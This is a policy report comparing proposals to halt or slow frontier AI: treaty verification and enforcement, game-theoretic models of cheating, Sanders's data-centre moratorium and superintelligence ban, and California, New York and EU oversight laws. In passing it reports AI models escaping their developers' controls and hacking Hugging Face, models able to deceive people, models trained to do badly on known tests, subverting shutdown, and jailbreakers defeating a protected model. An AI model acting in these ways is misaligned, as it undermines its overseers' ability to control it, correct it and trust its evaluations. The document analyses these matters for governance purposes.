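One check relies on the fact that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at scale. A secret team could invent an algorithm on eight chips but would want a big cluster to test it properly, and big clusters would be under surveillance. Inspectors there would review the training code for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A new method would be evidence of illegal research, even if the inspectors never found the laboratory.

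For entirely secret projects, governments would depend on spies and informers. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers as America's financial regulator does, with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to their families. Whistleblowing channels, interviews, intelligence work and signed statements could all start quickly. Monitoring what people use the chips for needs much more development, and Scher is unsure how well the whole system would work. The worst case is a secret data centre running AI models that can do research themselves, because it would need few staff, leaving few people to interview or turn informer. Scher acknowledges that many of these powers would also appeal to a government that wanted to watch its critics.

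Another weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each refuse an inspection of itself. A country could request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would have to approve the request by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, gives the host no right of refusal, though no country has ever used its inspection power.

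### Punishing cheats and outsiders

Members would not sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The drafters cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

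They put these threats in writing so that nobody could misjudge them, and the threats might well deter a small or middling power. It is much less plausible that the United States or China would bomb the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons. A threat to resume development is more believable between those two, but it works only if a government discovers a violation early enough for resuming to make a difference.

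### The shrinking time to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) tries to calculate how long a country would have to respond if its rival broke the agreement. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts from the objection, raised by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others, that restraint may hand the lead to a rival. If both countries stop improving their models but keep building data centres, the gap between their best models stays the same. But a programme that starts cheating in the second year has more compute than one that started in the first, so it takes less time to reach the frozen frontier and the other side has less time to respond.

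In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader when the pause begins. If it started cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its early progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. If it started cheating after a year, catching up would take 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if it is caught in time, both race. With these payoffs, cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 per cent. The less time there is to respond, the more intense and expensive monitoring must be to keep the chance of detection that high, and eventually the countries would rather race than pay for it. In Gan's model, this happens when the response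 time falls below 6.89 months, in month 18.9 of the pause. Cooperation could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but neither country would sign the treaty if it cost twice as much.

The case of two equal rivals is easier to work by hand. Say that a country wins by secretly making as much progress as a full-speed programme would have made in the first 12 months. In Gan's model compute doubles every six months, but it takes four times the compute to double the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. If cheating begins *d* months into the pause, Gan's formula for the months needed comes to:

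12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

This gives 12 × log₂(2), or 12 months, at the start, 12 × log₂(1.5), or 7.0 months, after one year, and 12 × log₂(1.25), or 3.9 months, after two years. The result drops below the critical 6.89 months in month 12.4, earlier than in the main example because these rivals have no gap to close.

Gan says the numbers are illustrative. The evidence doesn't establish how much governments value winning, and other reasonable choices change the dates a lot. With the risks of catastrophe from Gan's simulation, for example, an agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Whichever values are chosen, the response time shrinks as long as compute grows and the frontier stays frozen.

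The model also has a lower standard of success than the treaty. A 32 per cent chance of detection may be enough to discourage a calculating government, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, and MIRI's position is that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. Under Gan's formula, limiting a cheat's chance of success to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would require about four and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for in the example.

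### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a scenario. In it, the American and Chinese governments reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, told Axios that development should happen "over the course of many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Semafor that they are "not exactly de-growthers" and want the benefits of AI without the risks.

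The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. Like MIRI's draft, it would have both countries declare their compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. But it has no central regulator; each country regulates its own companies and lets the others check. Companies would open up their research, whereas MIRI would ban much of it. Under Plan A, frontier training is expected to continue until 2035, at levels far above MIRI's limits.

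Gan offers the model as a test for Plan A, whose pause would last 60 months. The table extends the formula for equal rivals to all 60 months. The last column uses a slower rate of compute growth.

| Months into the pause | Months to respond if compute doubles every 6 months | Months to respond if compute doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| 24 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
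| 36 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 48 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 5.3 |

If compute kept doubling every six months, each side would have only about 16 days to detect and answer a breakout by the end of Plan A's pause. No inspection system could be relied on to work that quickly. If compute doubled every two years, the response time would stay above the critical 6.89 months until about month 41, and if compute stopped growing, there would be no such deadline. Plan A's joint control over the supply of new chips therefore probably determines whether a five-year pause is possible. Verified safety research would also help. In Gan's main example, an agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9 if both countries commit to the same safety research and can check that the other is doing it.

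Gan's model fits Plan A only roughly, because its scale of capability ends at about the level where Plan A's pause would begin. Gan also imagines a whole national programme returning to full speed unnoticed. With inspectors in every large data centre, that would be more like an open breach, which might be detected within days. A project using only chips that inspectors had missed would be harder to detect but much slower. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects, but during the pause the open projects would not be advancing.

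### Losing the ability to stop

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) argues that the time left to begin a treaty is also short. It identifies 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they one day wanted to, and sorts them by how easily they could be reversed. A government that refuses inspections might change its mind. Chips scattered across many countries would be difficult to gather up again. Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to undo, since nobody can make researchers forget a discovery. Barnett cites estimates that this progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

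Creating a dangerous model is also close to irreversible. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. The best open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a company deleted them all, it could not prove this to a foreign government. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can do enough AI research to help build something worse, so developers may be close to building one.

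Barnett also claims that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A government that wants every developer to use a certain safety technique, or to train no faster than an agreed rate, has to know who is training what, and it has to check on rivals if it expects them to do the same. This argument is persuasive for international pacing, and it means people who want a slowdown and people who want a halt could work on the same chip registers and monitoring tools for years before they had to disagree. It is less persuasive for control-focused governance, since Barnett accepts that governments content with lower assurance, for instance through legal liability or companies' own safety reports, could do without much of this infrastructure.

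The paper recommends measures well short of a halt. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy it, and restrict exports of chip-making equipment. They would also require developers to report on capabilities and incidents. Barnett wants all this soon because there is no reliable sign of when it will be too late to act. But that argument would have been just as valid two years ago and will be just as valid in two years, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on keeping its options open.

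### How the halt would end

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. MIRI suggests that the restrictions might be lifted after alignment researchers have built up a years-long record of solving problems and agree on which methods work. Development would then continue in a single, internationally monitored project, with strong controls on misuse. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Meeting all the conditions could take decades.

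Finke's July 2026 paper treats the exit from a halt as a series of steps, in which the parties would raise the limit on training compute a little each time they met a condition. Finke judges possible conditions by how well they track the danger, whether anyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether earlier treaties have used anything similar. No condition does well on all four. For example, a long period without AI accidents would be easy to verify, but it would be little evidence that more powerful models are safe, and somebody who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident on purpose.

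Tests of safety techniques have similar problems. Finke describes a test in which Zou and colleagues paid people to try to make a protected model produce harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours, nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An exit condition based on the first result would have been met too soon.

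The two plans also differ in what happens if America and China cannot agree. Changing MIRI's draft treaty requires the consent of both, so either could keep the halt going indefinitely. Finke's agreement lapses after five years unless the parties accept new conditions or an extension, so either could end it by refusing. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone will prefer MIRI's arrangement, but a government that is unsure would be much more likely to sign Finke's.

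MIRI's draft also makes it harder to leave early than Finke's does. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Finke asks for four months' notice and doesn't require the country to surrender its chips. MIRI's terms are meant to stop a member from leaving in order to race to build superintelligence, as North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and went on to test a bomb. Finke includes a withdrawal clause because non-members might build frontier AI, and would drop it if none of them could.

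### China

China is the only country whose refusal to join would make a treaty pointless for the United States, and the same is true in reverse. Finke estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. The United States also has an advantage in hardware because most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, though China has a growing chip industry and smuggled chips.

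Gan's model suggests that this inequality both helps and hurts a treaty. It helps because a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up. A follower six months behind would need 12 months, but only 4.4 if it had as much compute as the leader, and deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This favours agreeing while the gap is wide. The inequality hurts because a country that expects to lose the race gets less out of a promise to share the future equally, so it is more tempted to cheat. If both sides expect the leader to have 55 per cent of the control after a race, rather than half, the last workable date for a treaty in Gan's model moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. American export controls on chips could therefore allow more time to respond but also, by widening the lead, make China less willing to keep a deal.

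The drafters acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty. China would have to freeze its models while they were behind American ones, and both countries would have to let in each other's inspectors. The best precedent is the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept anything similar for AI today, but thinks they might if they came to believe the alternative was a race to catastrophe. A war between the United States and China would rule out such a treaty. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace, but they too questioned whether an international agreement was feasible.

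The two governments have one small agreement to build on, a 2024 commitment to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. The MIRI treaty's drafters would extend this with a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The next steps would be a secure line between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of very large training runs. Limits on training would come only in the third stage. The early steps would not require either government to slow down or to believe that superintelligence is dangerous, and they would give each a better idea of how close the other was to building it. But they would take time, and both sides' compute would keep growing in the meantime.

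## Two bills in Congress to stop AI development

One country could start by halting AI development at home, without waiting for a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced two bills in 2026 that would have the United States do so. One would halt the construction of AI data centres. The other would ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models until a new federal department had written rules for them. Neither is likely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, but they show how a halt could be written into American law.

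### The data-centre moratorium

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), a Senate bill dated March 25, 2026, begins with a long list of quotations. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives AI a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and Elon Musk predicts that robots will replace all jobs. The list also includes a complaint that Mark Zuckerberg is building a data centre the size of Manhattan. The bill's demands are just as varied. According to Noor's Guardian report, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the House version, presented the moratorium as a way to allow time for strong federal guardrails.

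The moratorium would cover any facility that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. It would also cover any facility with a capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or racks that can each take 20 kilowatts or more. This second test applies whatever the machines are used for, so it could cover a large cloud or scientific computing centre that does little AI work. Connected sites under one owner count as a single facility, so a company couldn't avoid the moratorium by dividing a big project into small ones.

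Under the bill, construction and upgrades could in effect neither "commence nor proceed", so half-built sites would stand idle. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, so a company that replaced failed chips with newer ones might be breaking the law.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met these conditions:

- Federal officials must review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
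- Workers must benefit from AI. Congress would have to adopt policies to prevent job losses from AI and make sure that the companies' wealth reached the public.
- Any data centre built afterwards must not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. It must create union jobs and take no subsidies, and the communities it affects must be able to reject it.

The new legislation would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Only the first condition has much to do with the dangers of frontier AI. Even if Congress passed a very strict safety law, construction would still be illegal if nobody had worked out how to prevent AI from displacing workers. But one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later majority could repeal the act, so the conditions are in practice a bargaining position.

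The Secretary of Energy would enforce the bill and could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines. The secretary would also publish a report every three months on each data centre's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and wages. The report would not have to include how many chips a site holds or what it trains on them. That is a missed opportunity, because inspectors would first need a count of chips for any of the treaties in the previous section.

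### Existing compute and foreign sites

The bill would stop companies from building data centres but not from using the ones they have. Even a site at the 20-megawatt threshold could run about 14,000 H100 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and the rest of the server. According to the MIRI treaty proposal, 16 H100s can perform about 10^22 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 14,000 would pass California's frontier threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 80 days. The leading companies have much larger sites than this.

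Algorithmic progress would also make their existing chips more productive. At the rate Carlsmith cites, the same chips could do the work of nearly three times as many after a year. The moratorium would slow frontier AI compared with a continued building boom, perhaps by a lot after a few years, but it would not pause it.

Companies with money for data centres but nowhere in America to build them would look abroad. To prevent this, Sanders's bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to block the sale of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for large-scale training or use of models, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. *Section by Section*, the bill's plain-language summary, describes the aim as promoting "global AI safety coordination".

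Few if any countries already have such laws, and the United States would not have them either when the ban began, so the bill would at first cut off AI hardware for allies and rivals alike. That would make it much harder to move a cancelled project from Virginia to the Gulf, for example. But companies could still rent space in foreign data centres that already have chips. Foreign buyers would also turn to chips made without American technology, which would help China's chip makers find customers. Because the bill defines hardware to include any product containing an integrated circuit, officials would have to work out what foreign buyers meant to do with even ordinary computers, and smugglers have already evaded narrower controls.

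Two of the quotations in the bill illustrate this difficulty. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sanders cites both as support for regulation and reasonable pauses, but the moratorium would require going first, which neither man offered to do.

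The industry's objections are mostly economic. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and "eliminate hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. It also predicted billions in lost local tax revenue and higher costs for families. The coalition has an obvious interest in making these predictions, but suddenly stopping half-finished projects would put construction workers out of work.

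The moratorium on construction does little alone, but it could be useful combined with a pause on training, which is a better argument for it than its sponsors make. If compute stopped growing, a pause on training would avoid both the overhang and the shrinking response time in Gan's model.

The House version, H.R. 9442, dates from June 24. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists Ocasio-Cortez and 14 other Democrats as the only sponsors, among them Rashida Tlaib, Maxine Waters and James McGovern. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee. Sanders introduced the Senate version alone, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Neither bill had advanced further by the end of August.

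### New York and Maine

States can stop construction too. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order making New York the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. The law firm Linklaters explains in *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* that the order suspends state environmental permits for one year for data centres that "consume or can consume" at least 50 megawatts. Sataua (2026) reports in *‘New York will lead the way’* that the pause runs until July 2027, while regulators write standards on energy demand and environmental effects. Smaller facilities that serve hospitals and universities can go ahead, according to Quartz (2026).

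Hochul said that data centres threatened to push up household bills and "deplete our natural resources", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). The order's purpose is to protect the environment and the electricity grid, not to address the danger of advanced AI. It would also have little effect on frontier AI, because developers can build in other states and New York has hardly any data centres, as the headline of Izaguirre's *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* (2026) notes.

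They do have plans, however. By Linklaters' count, the projects in the queue to connect to New York's grid in May 2026 would need nearly 12 gigawatts in total. More than 8 gigawatts of that joined the queue in 2025.

New York's legislature had wanted to go further. On June 4 it passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would place a one-year moratorium on new permits for data centres with a peak load above 20 megawatts. Its supporters' case was again about electricity, water and household bills. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* describes an "already constrained and aging grid" and points to Virginia and Georgia, where bills have risen for people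 living near new data centres.

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide data center moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project with "strong local support from its host community and region", as Tom's Hardware reported in *New York enacts one-year data center ban*. Local interests blocked the moratorium in Maine, though they also led New York to enact one. People who want to stop frontier AI may find allies in these campaigns, but those allies could well drop their opposition if someone offers them cheaper electricity.

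### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders's second bill deals with the models themselves. He announced it on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The sponsors partly justify the bill by citing recent cases in which AI models escaped their developers' controls, including the July breach of Hugging Face.

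The sponsors also want to hold companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted that Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate without safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. In the sponsors' view, none of the three had done anything meaningful to act on these commitments.

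The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and systems with certain warning signs, temporarily pause other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system qualifies if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first definition concerns ability and the second concerns power, which is also how the Future of Life Institute's definition differs from ControlAI's.

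A court would have trouble applying either definition. To apply the first, someone has to decide which humans to compare the system with, since a model can beat the average person at tax law and lose to a tax lawyer. Whether a system wins in "most" domains also depends on whether medicine is one domain or fifty, and on whether physical work counts. The second definition is clearer about what the sponsors fear, but nobody can run a realistic test of whether a system could destroy humanity, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

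The sponsors had already changed the wording once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of September 3, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Matching humans is closer to the usual idea of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, than to superintelligence. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If so, the early wording might have banned Astra. The later wording is narrower, because a system has to beat humans and do so in most domains.

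### Would the bill ban models already on sale?

The higher bar matters less than it seems, because the bill also bans systems that might be on the way to superintelligence. It calls the warning signs "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

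- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. Using such a system only within a company would count as deploying it.

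Any chatbot on sale can write a convincing scam email or bluff in a card game, so on a plain reading every one of them is able to deceive humans. A court might prefer a narrower reading that requires a model to mislead people deliberately to achieve a goal, but the models would probably meet that test too. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a page from Rep. Sherman's office about a different bill, cites research in Nature that identified models capable of deliberate deception, cheating and even plotting murder in pursuit of a single goal. A congressman's summary is weak evidence about any particular product. But the trait as Roll Call describes it is a capacity, so a prosecutor would have to show only that a model can deceive people, however rarely it does so.

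The case on AI research is even stronger, because the sponsors make it themselves. When they announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, concludes that the bill would outlaw what frontier laboratories are building now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. That may or may not meet the bill's "greatly accelerate" wording, but a system that automates AI research falls under the ban whether or not it speeds the research up.

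Whether a system has the other two traits depends on where officials draw the line. A good search engine gives some help to a would-be weapons designer. As for modifying its own functions, a model that can write and run code might be able to retrain a copy of itself, or it might only be able to edit its own settings file.

On an ordinary reading, a leading model now on sale would have at least one precursor trait and probably several. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs that AI could bring. The ban would not cover many narrow systems, such as one that only reads X-rays, but it would cover general-purpose models. Because the ban includes possession, anyone who kept a downloaded copy of a capable open-weight model would seem to be breaking the law.

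Congress could fix some of this by replacing "deceive humans" with something like "mislead its developers about its own actions during a safety test." It could also name a test and a score for each trait, as Shah's proposal for a conditional pause would do. But developers can train a model to do badly on a known test, and a fixed score soon goes out of date. The sponsors' broad wording avoids both problems by covering nearly everything, but it would also give a great deal of power to whoever decides which violations to prosecute.

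### The pause, the department and the penalties

The pause is easier to apply because it has a numerical threshold, covering systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty and a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-V3 exceeds MIRI's limit but would fall below this one. As with any compute threshold, better algorithms would allow more capable models to be trained below it, though the ban on precursor traits would still apply to those models.

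The pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This is the "regulatory pause" from the 2023 debate. Anyone could check whether the department had staff and rules, but meeting those conditions would be little evidence that AI had become safer. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, but the pause would then continue indefinitely. An administration that wanted American companies to race ahead would therefore have to quickly set up the department meant to restrain them.

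After the pause, a company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would go through several steps:

1. It would get a charter, or permission to operate, from the department.
2. It would submit a plan before starting to develop a system.
3. It would get the department's final approval before releasing the system to the public.

A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles. According to the September 3 summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

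These steps resemble the licensing that many supporters of control-focused governance want, but the ban on precursor traits complicates them. If nearly every frontier model has such a trait, those models would still be illegal after the pause ended, and companies would have to remove the trait before resuming. It may be possible to train a model to refuse to help with weapons, though users often find ways around refusals. It is much less clear how anyone would remove the ability to do AI research, which is largely programming and mathematics, from a model that is good at both. Read strictly, the bill is closer to a permanent halt at some level below today's frontier than to a pause.

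A person who violated the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action to dissolve the company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business. The penalties would also apply to attempts to get around the ban or the pause.

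Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. There is a good reason to include it. Developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so a law that punished only deliberate attempts to build superintelligence might never apply to anyone. But recklessness is a fair standard only if people know what they must not risk. An engineer who trains a somewhat better coding model, knowing that it might "greatly accelerate" research, could not be sure whether they were breaking the law.

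The pause would stop large training runs, but companies could presumably keep buying chips and building data centres. If the department took two years to get started, a large stock of new compute would be ready when the pause ended. The data-centre bill would freeze the stock of compute but let training continue. Together, the bills would restrict both training and compute, as MIRI's treaty does, but Sanders has not combined them, and Casar is not among the listed sponsors of the House data-centre bill.

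### Going first

Some employees of the leading companies endorsed the superintelligence ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

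The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, was more guarded. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for "taking superintelligence seriously" and pressing Congress to act, but said that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He did not describe that approach in the statement. Three weeks earlier, he had called in an op-ed for President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end what he called reckless competition. This suggests he would want the approach to include an agreement with China, which a domestic ban cannot provide.

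Others, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement first. Casar replied that leaving companies to make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what Chinese companies would do while American ones waited for a department to hire its staff. MIRI estimates that China would need only about six months to catch up, which makes this a serious problem even for people who want a halt.

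The bill partly addresses this by making an international ban on superintelligence US policy and having the new department work with the State Department on agreements, with export controls as a further tool. An American law might also persuade Beijing that Washington was serious. But the American pause would not depend on any agreement, and President Trump, who would have to negotiate one, doesn't want it. In the week the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Xi was in Washington on a state visit the same week, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with him.

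### Prospects

Sanders sponsors the Senate version of the superintelligence ban, S. 5493, and Casar leads the effort in the House. The Associated Press considered the ban unlikely to pass, noting that Congress has struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules. Both of Sanders's bills will lapse if they have not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

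In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the new Congress, and thought it might even attract some Republicans. Such a bill would not need to define superintelligence or create a new department, but it would still have to define when ordinary use of AI in research becomes recursive self-improvement. When the interviewer asked how that would work in practice, Casar referred back to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

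## Oversight laws already passed in California, New York and the EU

Sanders's bills are still in committee, but supporters of control-focused governance already have laws to work with. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed New York's RAISE Act, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

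The table gives the main terms of each law. The California terms come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act. The New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that amended the RAISE Act. The EU column covers the strictest tier of the AI Act's rules, which applies to models that pose "systemic risk".

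| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | All providers of such models |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
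| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff | No provision of its own | Confidential channel to the regulator |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

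### What it cost to pass them

SB 53 was California's second attempt. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, got a tougher bill, SB 1047, through the legislature. Before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 would have needed an independent audit every year. The attorney general could have sought an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

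Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by size but drops the provisions that would have constrained companies most. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals included a "kill switch" and third-party audits, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the tech industry's lobbying weakened the law. The companies' opposition therefore explains the changes better than Newsom's stated reason for the veto does.

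Legislators narrowed SB 53 further before passing it. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version applied the fullest duties starting at $100 million in revenue and required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. The final act raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and dropped both the shutdown disclosure and the audits planned for 2030. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

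Much the same happened in New York. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists its maximum fines as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentages would give for a $100 million training run. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December only after she and the legislature agreed on changes. In her memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

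The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced most of the text with California's. They cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent and removed the ban on risky releases, but made the law stricter in one respect by lowering the casualty threshold. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the original bill counted an event as critical harm if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. The final act's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50.

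In both states, the legislature was willing to pass a tougher law than the governor would sign, and had to drop any duty not to release a dangerous model to get the governor's signature. The governors may now accept a tougher law. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its own models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

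### Making companies keep their own promises

SB 53 lets developers decide what their safety policies contain. It "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California Assembly analysis of the bill. Each large company must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it secures its model files and how it uses outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

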